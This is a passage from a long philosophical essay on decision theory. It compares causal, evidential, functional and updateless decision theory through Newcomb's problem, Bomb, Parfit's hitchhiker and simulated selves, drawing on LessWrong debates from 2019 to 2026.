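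In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz makes the same comparison with a simpler case, Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she thinks you would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem, and nothing if she thinks you would take one. A transparent box holds $1,000. Everyone takes both boxes in this case, but people who would one-box in the original problem get $1,000, while people who would two-box get $1,001,000. One reader answered that trustworthy people are often rewarded in everyday life, and such demons are rare. That seems right, but it makes the case for FDT depend on what the world is like.

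To build a successful agent, Schwarz would keep CDT and change the agent's values, giving it some concern for others. Under CDT, twins who care equally about each other should already cooperate. CDT also implies that a man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than protect himself should refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this will probably leave him alone. A CDT agent with concern for others would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and would still pay the $100 in Bomb if it were sure it was the real person.

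### The selfish person who sees the bomb

In a comment under MacAskill's essay, Wei Dai argued that one version of Bomb does count against updateless decision theory (UDT), but not the version in which the simulation sees an empty Left box. In that version, the simulation will obviously take Left, so the predictor will almost always leave Left empty. If you see a bomb there, she must have made her rare mistake, and your response to the bomb could not have affected her prediction. UDT therefore recommends Right.

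Suppose instead that the simulation sees a bomb. Now when you see one, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. If you are indexically selfish, you may reason that the simulation will end as soon as you choose, so if you are the simulation your choice makes no difference to you. If you are real, Left will burn you. You should therefore take Right. (An exchange in 2026 turned on what you should do if, as the simulation, you would care about the real person.)

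Dai argues that UDT can't give this answer because its utility function can't refer to "me", and he describes UDT as forcing an agent to be altruistic to its copies. This description is slightly too strong, since the function can favor one copy. But in Bomb, even a function that counts only the real person's welfare favors Left. The simulation takes Left for that person's sake, and the real person takes Left because the same policy governs both.

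Dai considers this a problem for UDT as a theory for humans, who plausibly have some indexically selfish values. He considers it less of a problem for artificial agents, since their designers have no good reason to give them such values.

Another commenter pointed out that even an indexically selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Perhaps Right looks correct only because she missed the chance to make a useful commitment. Dai agreed, but said the person could reply that she made no commitment and that Right is rational given her values. Dai didn't know how to answer her unless someone could show that those values are wrong. The commenter conceded that Right would be rational for her.

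This is the preference reversal from the copying case, but the person who honors her earlier wish to be bound to Left may burn to death, whereas the chooser who honored last night's wishes gave up only 1 unit of pleasure. Anyone who thinks the chooser should give because her earlier self wanted her to must explain why the same reason isn't enough here.

The commenter then suggested that she could adopt UDT from this point on. She would need a fixed utility function that counts only people who, like her, made no commitment and saw the bomb. This function ranks whole histories, so UDT can use it, and the commenter expected UDT to recommend Right.

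UDT's recommendation depends on how the utility function values a history in which no real person sees a bomb. Under a policy of taking Left, such a history is almost certain. If the function assigns it a value of 0 and assigns a positive value to a happy life minus $100, UDT recommends Right, because that policy makes it likely that a person who sees a bomb will exist and live happily. If the function instead counts only what such people lose by burning or paying, UDT recommends Left, because under that policy there will almost certainly be no such people.

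Neither line of thought resembles that of someone who simply doesn't want to burn. This supports Dai's reply that she would no longer be indexically selfish if she changed as suggested. She would be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, so she might want to think for much longer before changing. Until then, UDT would be incompatible with her values. She also has no reliable way to make the change permanent.

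### Adding up the selves

The commenter had a more general proposal. In simple worlds such as Bomb, an indexically selfish agent with a centred utility function u would prefer to commit to UDT with this uncentred function:

u′(w) = Σ u(w, i)

The sum runs over the individuals i in world w, and each term is how good w would be for the agent if she were i. She can rank worlds by this sum without knowing which individual she is.

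If there are n individuals and she thinks she is equally likely to be any of them, her expected utility for a policy is 1/n times its expected value under u′. If n is the same whatever happens, the two functions rank policies the same way. Adopting u′ before she learns who she is therefore makes her no worse off by her own standards, and it prevents a later reversal.

Bomb involves two individuals, the simulation and the real person. The simulation has nothing at stake, so the sum depends only on the real person's interests and favors Left. In the copying case, the sum favors giving, as equal concern for both people did. But once she knows she is the chooser, she has no selfish reason to replace u with u′.

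Choosing a sum settles several questions that selfishness left open, including how much each individual counts. The agent could multiply each person's term by a weight. A weight of 1 for one person and 0 for everyone else would make her selfish towards a fixed person. Equal weights make sense if she thinks she is equally likely to be anyone in the group.

She must also decide who belongs in the group. If it contains only her copies, she cares equally about them and nobody else. If it contains everyone, and u measures how well things go for the person at the center, then u′ is the total utilitarian's utility function. A selfish agent who knows she isn't her neighbor has no reason to include her neighbor, but she may have to if she follows Meacham in using the credences she should have had before any evidence.

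The commenter added that messier worlds are more confusing, because u′ may treat two agents alike even though they won't make the same decision. In a simple world, the agent can expect everyone whose interests she counts to follow the same policy. But if she adopts u′ and a stranger doesn't, she might give up 1 unit so that the stranger can have 2, while the stranger would never do the same for her. Her original reason for adopting the sum doesn't cover this case.

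Summing u across individuals raises another difficulty when their number can vary. Suppose one option leads to a single person with 3 units of pleasure, and another leads to two people with 1 unit each. The first option has the higher total, 3 to 2. If the agent adds 2 to every value of u, her selfish preferences stay the same, because the zero point is arbitrary in expected utility theory. But the totals become 5 and 6, so the second option now ranks higher. Averaging would avoid this, though it would also give the average utilitarian's answers to problems like the incubator. To use a sum, she has to decide how good a life must be before adding another one makes the world better, and her selfish preferences don't determine that threshold.

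## 2023: whether the dispute is about values or about rationality

In September 2023, the LessWrong writers omnizoid and Heighn debated FDT over several posts. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid argues that FDT may describe the kind of agent people want to be, but is a terrible account of what it is wise to do in a given situation. Suppose someone is likely to create only people who will later cut off their own legs for no benefit. Under FDT, those people should cut off their legs, because people with that disposition are more likely to exist. Omnizoid considers this plainly irrational once they do exist, and argues that irrational behavior remains irrational even if a demon rewards people for it.

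Heighn argues in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that it is wise to do X in some problem exactly when you should want to be an agent who does X, so these are not two separate questions. One reader suggested that the debaters stop using the word "rational" and say what effects they wanted a decision to have. In remarks published as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, the researcher Paul Christiano similarly thinks that people on the two sides mostly differ over which questions are interesting and what words like "right" mean. He says that even causal decision theorists would not recommend building an AI that uses CDT.

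A commenter under omnizoid's post suggested instead that the two sides disagree because they have different values. FDT's verdicts look like those of someone who values all copies of herself equally, while CDT's look like those of someone who cares only about the copy she finds herself to be. The commenter accepted that values and decision rules are strictly separate, but thought this difference in values reproduces the choices people usually attribute to the two theories. If so, the argument over which theory is more rational is mostly about words.

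Wei Dai called this a fair point. He thought it wasn't the only difference between CDT and UDT, but that it helped explain why many people find UDT counterintuitive. He corrected the idea that UDT requires an agent to value her copies equally. She can give them different weights, as long as those weights never change, whatever she observes. He also denied that the dispute was mostly about words. He argued that an agent with indexical values who follows CDT would have a reason to change both her rule and her values as soon as she could, so "just use CDT" doesn't settle what she should do.

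In *All of Heighn's Comments + Replies*, Heighn rejected the claim entirely, objecting that a decision theory doesn't value anything, since values come from the utility function. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent following FDT doesn't care about her twin at all. She just wants to get out of prison as soon as possible, and she recognizes that her twin will decide as she does. The commenter answered that this was a stronger case for FDT, and that the claim was about cases where one copy makes itself worse off to benefit others, such as Bomb and transparent Newcomb.

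Heighn is right that the expected utility formula doesn't set the utilities, whichever decision rule is used. But the commenter's claim is about which acts people defend, and it could be true even though FDT doesn't specify any values. If the dispute is about values, an agent who keeps CDT but changes her values should end up agreeing with FDT.

### Changing the values and keeping the rule

Nobody in the 2023 exchange tried this case by case, and the working that follows is not theirs. The impartial agents in the table count everyone's good equally. Under CDT and EDT, the agents update on what they see. Nobody else loses the money that a predictor pays out, and the agents are sure that they are not simulations. (The 2026 dispute was about predictors that simulate the chooser.)

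| Case | Selfish agent, CDT | Impartial agent, CDT | Impartial agent, EDT | Either agent, FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with a twin | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Newcomb's problem, nobody simulated | Takes both | Takes both | Takes one | Takes one |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Takes both | Takes both | Takes both | Takes one |
| Hitchhiker, driver keeps the money | Refuses | Pays if the driver needs it most | Pays if the driver needs it most | Pays |
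| Hitchhiker, money destroyed | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, money destroyed | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

If an agent has impartial values, CDT and FDT lead to the same choice in the twin case and, with some luck, in one version of the hitchhiker case. Impartial values make no difference in the other cases.

### Twins

Suppose each twin gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever her twin does, an agent who cooperates gives up 1 and her twin gains 2. So under CDT, a selfish agent defects and an agent who cares about the sum of both payoffs cooperates, as in the earlier version with dollars.

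People use this case against CDT because two selfish agents who follow it get 1 each when they could have had 2. If both agents are impartial, they get 2 each by following CDT, so the case no longer counts against it. They don't have to be fully impartial. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises her twin's by 2, so each will cooperate if she gives her twin's payoff more than half the weight she gives her own.

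An agent who cooperates under FDT may still be selfish. In the original case, a selfish agent who follows FDT and an impartial agent who follows CDT both cooperate, but for different reasons. They act differently if only one twin has a choice, and she can either keep 1 or give her twin 2. If the twins have always been separate people, the selfish agent keeps the 1, because no choice of her twin's depends on hers. The impartial agent gives the 2.

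The twins also illustrate Dai's correction. Suppose both of them care only about the left-hand twin, and each knows which one she is. The best policy under UDT is for the left-hand twin to defect and the right-hand twin to cooperate, which gives the left-hand twin 3 and the other nothing. UDT therefore allows an agent to value one copy and not the other, but it doesn't allow the right-hand twin to start caring about herself when she learns which one she is.

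Shared values also don't always replace the decision rule, even when the copies exist and care about each other. Suppose the twins get 2 each if both press a green button, 1 each if both press a red one, and nothing if they press different buttons. Let p be an impartial twin's probability that the other will press red. Under CDT, pressing green is worth 4(1 − p) to her and pressing red is worth 2p, so she presses red if p is above 2/3. If both twins start with p above 2/3, both press red and get 2 between them rather than 4. Under FDT, each twin compares both pressing green with both pressing red, and presses green. The twins have the same aims under both theories, so the difference must come from the rule.

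### One person and two boxes

Newcomb's problem need not involve a copy of the agent for her to care about. The predictor might work out what she will do by studying her decision procedure without running it, as a mathematician can prove what a program will print. The prediction still depends on what the procedure outputs, so an agent who follows FDT takes one box. An impartial agent who follows CDT takes both, because she reasons that this will bring in $1,000 more for whatever she wants to spend it on, and there is no one else in the case whose interests she could be neglecting.

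An impartial EDT agent takes one box, for the same reason as a selfish one. But EDT and FDT give different advice if the predictor relies on something that is only correlated with people's choices. In an example from omnizoid's later essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the predictor looks at whether the agent had a professor who took both boxes. An FDT agent then takes both, because the prediction doesn't depend on her decision procedure.

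The two writers disagreed about where to draw this line. MacAskill had described a predictor who inspects a lesion that causes people to take one box. Heighn says that the lesion's presence doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure, so the necessary link is missing. According to omnizoid, the link exists because the predictor's report depends on whether the lesion will make the person take one box. This disagreement would remain even if both writers resolved to give everything to charity.

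The disagreement between CDT and EDT is also separate from the one about updating. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes versions of CDT and EDT that both update on observations and evaluate actions, but CDT evaluates them using causal suppositions and EDT using conditional probabilities. Whether to update is a further choice, which begins to matter once the agent can look inside the boxes.

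### When the agent has already seen the result

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see inside both boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will leave the $1,000 in box A. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 when she sees the million, but take it if B is empty, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. With a policy of taking both, she can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so under FDT she leaves the $1,000 when she sees the million.

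Under both EDT and CDT, an agent who updates on seeing that box B is full compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. An impartial agent also takes the extra $1,000, though she may want it for famine relief. The commenter had described transparent Newcomb as a case where one copy makes a sacrifice for others, but there are no other copies if the predictor simulated nobody. Leaving the money then helps only by making B more likely to be full, and the agent can already see that it is.

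Parfit's hitchhiker is a better test because it adds another person. A reader of *Contra Heighn contra me contra Heighn contra me contra*, a later post by omnizoid, recommended replacing Schwarz's Procreation with this case, starting from the point where the agent has reached the city. Heighn had called Procreation unfair because it penalizes people specifically for following FDT. That objection doesn't apply to Parfit's hitchhiker, since the driver cares only whether her passenger will pay, not which theory the passenger follows.

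In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver wants the $1,000 for herself, so paying her in the city moves money from one person to another. If a dollar does equal good for both of them, an impartial agent who updates has no reason to prefer either outcome. But the agent could also give the money to someone else. Unless the driver needs it more than anyone else the agent could help, the agent will break her promise and send the $1,000 to famine relief. The driver will probably have foreseen this and left her in the desert, which leaves famine relief with less money too.

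Now suppose the driver asks the agent to burn $1,000 when they reach the city instead of paying. Burning it then helps nobody, so an impartial agent who updates refuses, as a selfish one does. An agent who follows FDT burns it, because agents who would burn it nearly always get a lift. Concern for other people can therefore lead an agent to give up the money, but only if someone else receives it, while FDT recommends giving it up either way.

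Different values could make the agent pay, or burn the money, under all of these rules, for example if she cared a great deal about keeping her word. But if we can choose her utilities freely enough, we can make any act come out best, and the commenter's claim would then be true of every dispute about decision rules. The claim was interesting because it named a specific difference in values, concern for one's copies, but that difference doesn't produce the payments.

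The counterfactual mugging is similar. After tails, an impartial agent who updates sees that paying Omega will benefit no one if the money goes to waste. A reader of omnizoid's post gave a simpler version, a gamble in which you pay $1 if a coin lands tails and receive $20 if it lands heads. It is worth $9.50 on average. But if you stop caring about the heads outcome once you have seen tails, you won't pay, and nobody who knows this will offer you the gamble unless they can enforce it. An advantage of this version is that it requires only an acquaintance who can tell whether you pay your debts, rather than a nearly infallible predictor.

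### "Me" and "the actual world"

An agent who pays Omega still counts the heads universe, which *Another attempt to explain UDT* weights equally with the tails universe. An agent who updates drops the heads universe because it isn't the actual one. But "actual" refers to whichever world the speaker is in, much as "I" refers to whoever is speaking.

These are separate indexicals, and an agent can care about one without the other. The table applies this distinction to the earlier copying case, where a chooser can take 1 unit of pleasure or give the other copy 2, and to the counterfactual mugging after tails. It assumes that every agent accepts that Omega's prediction depends on her choice.

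| | Counts only the actual world | Counts every possible history at its original odds |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about whoever "I" is | Takes the 1 unit, refuses Omega | Takes the 1 unit, pays Omega |
| Cares equally about all her copies | Gives the 2 units, refuses Omega | Gives the 2 units, pays Omega |

The commenter's description of CDT fits the top left cell, and the description of FDT was supposed to fit the bottom right. Getting from one to the other takes two changes, not one. (The egoist who pays Omega is a coherent character. Like Beluga's egoist, she thinks of the person who would have seen heads as herself, and she can do so without thinking this of a copy standing next to her.)

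Some people may see no difference between a copy in the next room and a version of themselves in the heads universe, because they believe both exist. A comment under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* says ignoring one's observations in this way fits very well with modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are as real as ours. If modal realism is true, someone who cares equally about everybody who exists has a reason to care about the people in the heads universe. But she still won't pay if she follows CDT, because handing over $100 in one universe doesn't cause Omega to predict anything in another. To pay, she would also have to accept a kind of dependence that isn't causal.

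In a later exchange, Anthony DiGiovanni asked Dai whether by "indexical values" he meant caring about the real world as opposed to counterfactual ones, or simply egoism. DiGiovanni thought there were compelling reasons to reject UDT without being an egoist. He says he cares intrinsically only about the real world, and he sees no independent support for the principles of consistency over time that people use to justify acting as if they cared about nonexistent worlds. He thinks it would be a mistake to pretend his preferences are different from what they are.

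In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, Dai agrees that an altruist could reject UDT in this way, but finds the position puzzling. If you care only about the real world and are sure there is only one, your later self shares your aims and knows more than you do about which world is real, so it seems odd to want to overrule that self. Dai would find it less puzzling if you believed in many worlds and kept narrowing your concern to the ones you might be in, since you and your later self would then have different values. But he thinks that would be a strange way to be an altruist.

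DiGiovanni replied with the hitchhiker example. At the cash machine, the later self is better off not paying. The earlier self, still in the desert, is better off if the driver predicts payment, so she has a reason to commit. This seems to answer Dai's puzzle. The earlier self wants to be bound because the driver will rescue her if he sees that she is, not because she distrusts her later self's judgment about the facts. By the time the later self decides whether to pay, the driver has already rescued her.

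This points to a practical difference between the two indexicals. An agent with steady impartial values has no reason to bind her better-informed self unless someone, such as a driver or Omega, predicts or otherwise responds to what she would do, or someone else's choice matches hers. Her preferences reverse only in these rather special situations. Indexical selfishness doesn't require them. In the copying case, the egoist wants to bind the chooser even if they both attend only to the actual world.

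### Dai's list of open problems

In the same month as the debate, Dai published a list of seven problems that had come out of work on UDT. The first is that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. He suggested that UDT's supporters might have interested more academic philosophers if they had presented it as a sign that decision theory was more puzzling than anyone had realized, rather than as a clear advance.

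One reader asked whether values without an indexical are also reflectively inconsistent if the agent updates. The case of the hitchhiker who is told to burn $1,000 suggests that they can be. In the desert, an impartial agent who updates would want to become someone who burns the money, but once in the city she would not want to burn it. So Dai's statement is true, but removing selfishness doesn't by itself make an agent reflectively consistent.

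Another item on the list is whether selfish agents always have a reason to change their decision theory. Suppose that most people in a large population follow UDT and a few follow CDT, nobody can tell who is who, and pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma once. With the payoffs used for the twins, and 90% of people following UDT, the UDT followers cooperate because this gets them 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, while they would get 1 if they all defected. The CDT followers defect and get 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 on average. A selfish CDT follower who switched to UDT would therefore get 1 less on average.

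Dai concluded from this that a CDT agent doesn't necessarily want to become more like a UDT agent. Another researcher thought it wasn't a serious problem for UDT, because it is always profitable to be able to cheat when everyone else believes that they can't. That seems fair, but it leaves a selfish person with no selfish reason to stop cheating. Whether she wants to change depends on whether other people can detect what she is like. An impartial agent would cooperate here under CDT, since each act of cooperation adds 1 to the total.

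### Can copies negotiate?

Vanessa Kosoy, who develops mathematical theories of learning agents, replied that she had made progress on several of Dai's problems. Her theory allows agents who care only about their own observations, which is a kind of indexical value, but copies who exist at the same time value each other symmetrically. She didn't think this symmetry ruled out the theory as a description of human values. She argued that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so someone who fails to do so is being irrational.

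Kosoy compared the conflict between copies to hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight a person gives to a future benefit falls steeply with delay at first and then more slowly. The person who planned to wait for a benefit of 130, but then took 100 instead, discounted in this way. She thinks both are disagreements in values between copies of you, who are separated by time in hyperbolic discounting and by space in the conflict between copies. Such disagreements may accurately describe human psychology, but in her view a rational agent should resolve them by internal negotiation and end up with one coherent set of aims.

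Hyperbolic discounters and egoists with copies face problems of the same form. In Lewis's terms, one utility function over centred worlds favours different actions when the centre moves to a later time or to another person. It would be hard to explain why a rational agent must resolve one kind of disagreement but may keep the other. Someone who already thinks that hyperbolic discounters should resolve theirs has some reason to think the same of egoists with copies.

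But successive selves are much better placed to negotiate. The person who took the 100 still valued the 130 at 78, so anything worth more than 22 to her now would have made her wait. The chooser in the copying case compares 1 unit with nothing, because she puts no weight on the other person's pleasure.

Successive selves also face the same choice repeatedly. One of omnizoid's readers gave the example of deciding whether to exercise today. If you skip it today, you will probably skip it tomorrow, so you should ask whether you want to be the kind of person who skips it. CDT also supports this conclusion, because each self wants the later ones to exercise and can help cause them to do so by exercising now.

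Copies might be in a similar position if they took turns. Suppose there are ten rounds, and each copy chooses in five of them. Each gets 5 units if they always take and 10 if they always give. If each could stop giving when the other stopped, two selfish copies would have a good reason to start giving, at least if neither knew which round would be the last. But if the same copy always chooses, she gets 10 units by taking and nothing by giving, and the other copy has no way to reward or punish her.

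Kosoy's own account of bargaining has the same implication. In the theory she sketched for Dai, agents begin by demanding the best outcome they could hope for and gradually lower their demands until some group of them can guarantee what its members are asking. She corrected some of her claims while explaining the theory, but she listed as one of its properties that every agent ends up with at least as much as it could have secured alone. The chooser can secure 1 unit alone, so unless the other copy can compensate her for giving it up, she takes it, as she would have without negotiating.

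If payment is possible, the chooser will accept any deal that leaves her with more than 1 of the 2 units. This still differs from equal concern for both copies, which would also allow a deal that left her with none. Before the copying, when the egoist would gladly have settled on equal concern, there was only one person, so she had nobody to negotiate with. She could make the commitment that Kosoy recommends, but it would be her own decision rather than a bargain, and it would be sensible only if she already thought of both people as her future.

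## 2026: whether a simulated self would care about the real one

The egoist in the copying case knows which of the two people she is by the time she has to choose, but someone facing a predictor may not. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem builds an accurate model of you, shows it two boxes and sees which it takes. The model seems to remember your life and reasons as you do. So when you are in front of two boxes, you might be the model, and the predictor might be waiting to see what you take before deciding whether to fill box B.

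The argument suits people who want to take one box without giving up CDT. If you are the simulation, your choice to take one box causes the predictor to fill it, so the argument doesn't need FDT's idea that your choice determines what your procedure outputs elsewhere, even in the past.

Dr Evil reasoned in much the same way in Elga's 2004 paper, surrendering because he might be his own duplicate. By 2019, Dai was applying the same doubt to Bomb. A commenter in that discussion pointed out that a predictor might not need to simulate anyone, but suggested that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent might have to be conscious too, even if it isn't a simulation. This would extend the argument to many predictors, though not to one who only checks whether you have a certain gene.

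### What one-boxing is worth if you may be the simulation

The people who argued about this in 2026 gave no figures, so the sums here for Newcomb's problem and Bomb are not theirs. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation and puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulation takes only B. You follow CDT, you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and you care about how much money the real person gets. If you are the simulation, one-boxing gets the real person an extra $1,000,000. If you are real, it costs you $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is

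0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

One-boxing is therefore the better choice. This holds whenever the chance that you are the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, so the probabilities don't need to be equal. Weatherson's doubts about exact credences make little difference here.

Now suppose you care only about yourself, whoever you are. One-boxing gains you nothing if you are the simulation, because the box it fills is the real one, and it costs you $1,000 if you are real. That is an expected loss of $500, so you take both boxes. You would also take both if the simulation lasted long enough for you to spend simulated money, because two simulated boxes hold $1,000 more than one.

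A simulation needs very little concern for the real person to have a reason to one-box. If it values a dollar for the real person at s times a dollar for itself, one-boxing gains 0.5 × s × $1,000,000 − $500, which is positive when s is above 0.001. This concern can also be selfish. If you are selfish towards a fixed person, the one who will leave the room with real money, you will take one box for that person's sake even if you turn out to be the simulation.

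### Two stable answers in Bomb

One reader in 2026 asked why a follower of FDT facing Bomb shouldn't take Left unless there is evidence of a bomb there. Dai's two versions of the case imply that this policy works only if the simulation sees an empty Left box. If the simulation sees a bomb, the policy makes it take Right, and the predictor then puts a bomb in the real Left box.

Suppose the simulation does see the bomb and the note. If you are disposed to take Right when you see a bomb, the simulation and the real person will both see one, and you are equally likely to be either. If you are disposed to take Left, the simulation sees a bomb but the real person almost never does, so you are almost certainly the simulation. Your chance of being real therefore depends on what you are disposed to do. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where both face the boxes whatever they choose.

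Let burning to death be as bad as losing $10,000,000. If you follow CDT and care about the real person, the expected costs to that person are:

| Your disposition | Chance that you are real | Cost of taking Left | Cost of taking Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Right | 1/2 | $5,000,000 | $100 |
| Take Left | About 10⁻²⁴ | Almost nothing | Almost $10,000,000 |

In the top row, taking Left burns you if you are real and saves the real person $100 if you are the simulation. Taking Right costs the real person $100 either way. In the bottom row, you are almost certainly the simulation, and if you take Right, the predictor will put a bomb in front of a real person who is disposed to take Left.

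Each disposition is stable, since CDT gives you no reason to depart from it. The disposition to take Left is better, because it saves the real person $100, but someone disposed to take Right can't reach it by changing a single choice. The twins who both press red have the same problem. If the contents of Left cost only $150, Right would no longer be stable, because Left would cost $75 on average and Right $100.

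An indexically selfish person takes Right whatever her disposition. When she is disposed to take Right, Left costs her $5,000,000 on average and Right costs her $50. When she is disposed to take Left, Left costs her about 10⁻¹⁷ dollars and Right about 10⁻²². Right is still cheaper, but by so little that she would stay with Left if more than about one part in a trillion trillion of her concern were for the real person.

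### The objection from self-interest

In June 2026, omnizoid, who also writes as Bentham's Bulldog, published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He spends much of the essay arguing that FDT gives no advice until someone explains when two processes run the same algorithm, and what other algorithms would do if yours gave a different output. He also argues that where people agree on what FDT recommends, its recommendations are implausible, with Bomb as his main example. Some defenders of FDT had replied that he might be the simulation, which he found bizarre for two reasons, one about self-interest and one about consciousness.

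His objection starts from the premise that decision theory "generally assumes that you're self-interested". If he were the algorithm, he would care about the algorithm and not about his real-world self, so he wouldn't mind how its output affected that self.

Expected utility theory doesn't assume that the chooser is selfish, and the same essay explains that utility measures whatever you are optimizing for. But most of the examples do pay the chooser, and Bomb depends on your not wanting to burn. If the chooser is indexically selfish, omnizoid is right, because a simulated egoist has no reason to help the person outside. The objection fails if the chooser is instead selfish towards a fixed person.

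FDT doesn't depend on the simulation argument, though. It recommends one-boxing even if the predictor works out your choice without simulating you. If omnizoid's objection succeeds, it doesn't change FDT's verdicts, but FDT's defenders lose a way to make those verdicts attractive to people who reason causally.

The essay also presents a new version of omnizoid's 2023 case about people who cut off their own legs, which is a harder test of whether a simulation would care about the real person. A predictor puts everyone into a deep sleep, simulates each person with 99.9% accuracy, and wakes only those it predicts will cut off a leg thirty years later. FDT again recommends cutting off the leg, even though you are already awake.

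If you might be the simulation, cutting off your leg might cause the real person to be woken. A simulation in Newcomb's problem gives up nothing that matters to it by taking one box, but this simulation may feel the pain of losing a leg. Someone could easily care enough about the real person to take one box and still refuse to cut off a leg.

### "Kind of incoherent"

A LessWrong commenter answered that FDT and every other decision rule become "kind of incoherent" for an indexically selfish agent, which the commenter claimed not to be. If simulated, the commenter would want the version outside the simulation to be happy and the world in general to be good. The commenter added that materialism leaves personal identity ill-defined and makes selfishness irrational, and that omnizoid had written a post about this himself. The commenter therefore didn't blame FDT for working badly for selfish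 agents.

Another comment in the same discussion uses scoops of ice cream to illustrate the trouble with the copying case. "Incoherent" here means that the agent's preferences reverse, not that they break the axioms at any one moment.

Someone who agrees with Hedden that no requirements of rationality apply across times can accept the reversal and deny that anything has gone wrong. A reader who ranks EDT above FDT similarly called it wishful thinking to suppose that the true theory of rationality must be consistent over time. The example also won't persuade omnizoid, who already accepts that a disposition to act irrationally can be useful.

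The claim about every decision rule also leaves out a difference between the rules. In Bomb, CDT recommends Right to an indexically selfish person at the moment of choice, whereas EDT's recommendation depends on how she feels about being a simulation. Taking Left would be strong evidence that she is one, while taking Right would leave her an even chance of being real. If she minds only the fire and the fee, Left costs her almost nothing and Right costs her $50 on average, so she takes Left. But the simulation ends after it chooses, and the real person has a happy life ahead. If that life is worth more than $100 to her, she takes Right, because taking Right is better evidence that she is the real person.

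FDT also lacks a rule for deciding who counts as the same person. If the selfish woman's procedure outputs "Left", the person who benefits is almost always a real person who sees an empty box. When she is looking at a bomb, she has to decide whether that person counts as her. This is closer to a lack of definite advice than to a reversal of preferences. It supports the commenter's view that indexical selfishness is a problem for FDT, but not the view that CDT has the same problem.

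### What the reply defends

The simulation argument works for people like the commenter, who care about the real person and so have a reason to take one box even if they are the simulation. But they would also take one box under CDT, with an expected gain of $499,500. Their values make FDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem easier to accept but don't give them a reason to prefer FDT to CDT.

They have such a reason in Bomb, where CDT can leave them with a stable disposition to take Right. FDT recommends Left because it compares both people taking Left with both taking Right. FDT also recommends one-boxing when the predictor simulates nobody. In that case there is no simulation to care about its real counterpart, so the commenter would have to defend FDT on other grounds.

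The appeal to materialism adds less than it seems to. Like the older argument from Parfit's reductionism, it needs several further premises to show that selfishness is irrational. Even if selfishness is irrational, a selfish person still has aims and can ask how best to pursue them. It may be awkward for omnizoid to rely on selfishness when he once argued against it, but someone else could make the same objection.

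The commenter also has to explain the special concern for "the version of me outside the sim". If identity is too ill-defined to justify selfishness, it is unclear why that version should matter more than anyone else. In Bomb, wanting the world to be good is enough reason for a simulated self to help the real one, because the real person is the only one left in the universe. In Newcomb's problem, it is enough only if the $1,000,000 would do more good in box B than wherever the predictor would otherwise leave it.

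An egoist could come to care about the real person by changing her values before the prediction, like the agents in *Where do selfish values come from?* that freeze their values before they learn more. Once she is in front of the boxes, she no longer has a selfish reason to change them.

### Could you know that you are conscious?

The objection from consciousness is that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. Since omnizoid knows that he is conscious, he would then know that he isn't the simulation.

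The commenter replied that if you can tell this about yourself, you and the simulation differ in a way that affects your decisions, so the simulation is a poor guide to what you will do. Another reader said that the stipulation effectively rules out such predictors.

This reply is convincing if consciousness affects what people do. Suppose you take Right because you notice that you are conscious. A simulation without consciousness couldn't notice this, so it might take Left. A predictor who ignored something that changes people's choices could hardly be wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases.

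But some philosophers believe that consciousness has no effect on behavior. On their view, an unconscious simulation that understood nothing could produce the same sentences as you, including "I know that I am conscious, so I am real", and take the same box. You would be right that you were real, and the prediction would still be accurate. The commenter doesn't rule this out, because they assume that knowing you are conscious must affect what you do.

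Even on that view, appealing to consciousness does little to help you escape the problem in Bomb. If your reasoning from consciousness leads you to take Right, the simulation will imitate that reasoning and take Right too, and the predictor will place the bomb. A follower of FDT can therefore accept that you know you are real and still recommend Left, because you and the simulation make the same choice. If the stipulation is possible, the objection defeats the argument that you may be the simulation, but it doesn't defeat FDT.

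It may not be possible to stipulate that the simulation is unconscious. If any accurate enough model of a conscious mind is itself conscious, as the 2019 commenter suggested, then the predictor cannot be reliable unless its simulation is conscious. Materialists disagree about whether such a model would be conscious, since some think consciousness depends on the biology of living brains.

### Pragmatic FDT

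In July 2026, a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT answered omnizoid with a version called pragmatic FDT, mainly to address the complaint that nobody can say when two processes run the same algorithm. MacAskill had illustrated that complaint with a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. If the sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, the two calculators work out different things, but if it means the opposite, they do the same sums in different notation. MacAskill thinks the physical processes alone don't settle which is true.

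Pragmatic FDT makes it unnecessary to settle this. Two functions f and g count as equivalent if some reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs turns one into the other:

g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹

To get g's answer, you translate its input into an input for f, run f, and translate the result back. For the calculators, the relabelling doesn't change the inputs but flips the sign of the outputs. A reader of omnizoid's essay also thought the calculators run one algorithm with different labels, and referred to work by the philosopher David Chalmers on when a physical system carries out a computation.

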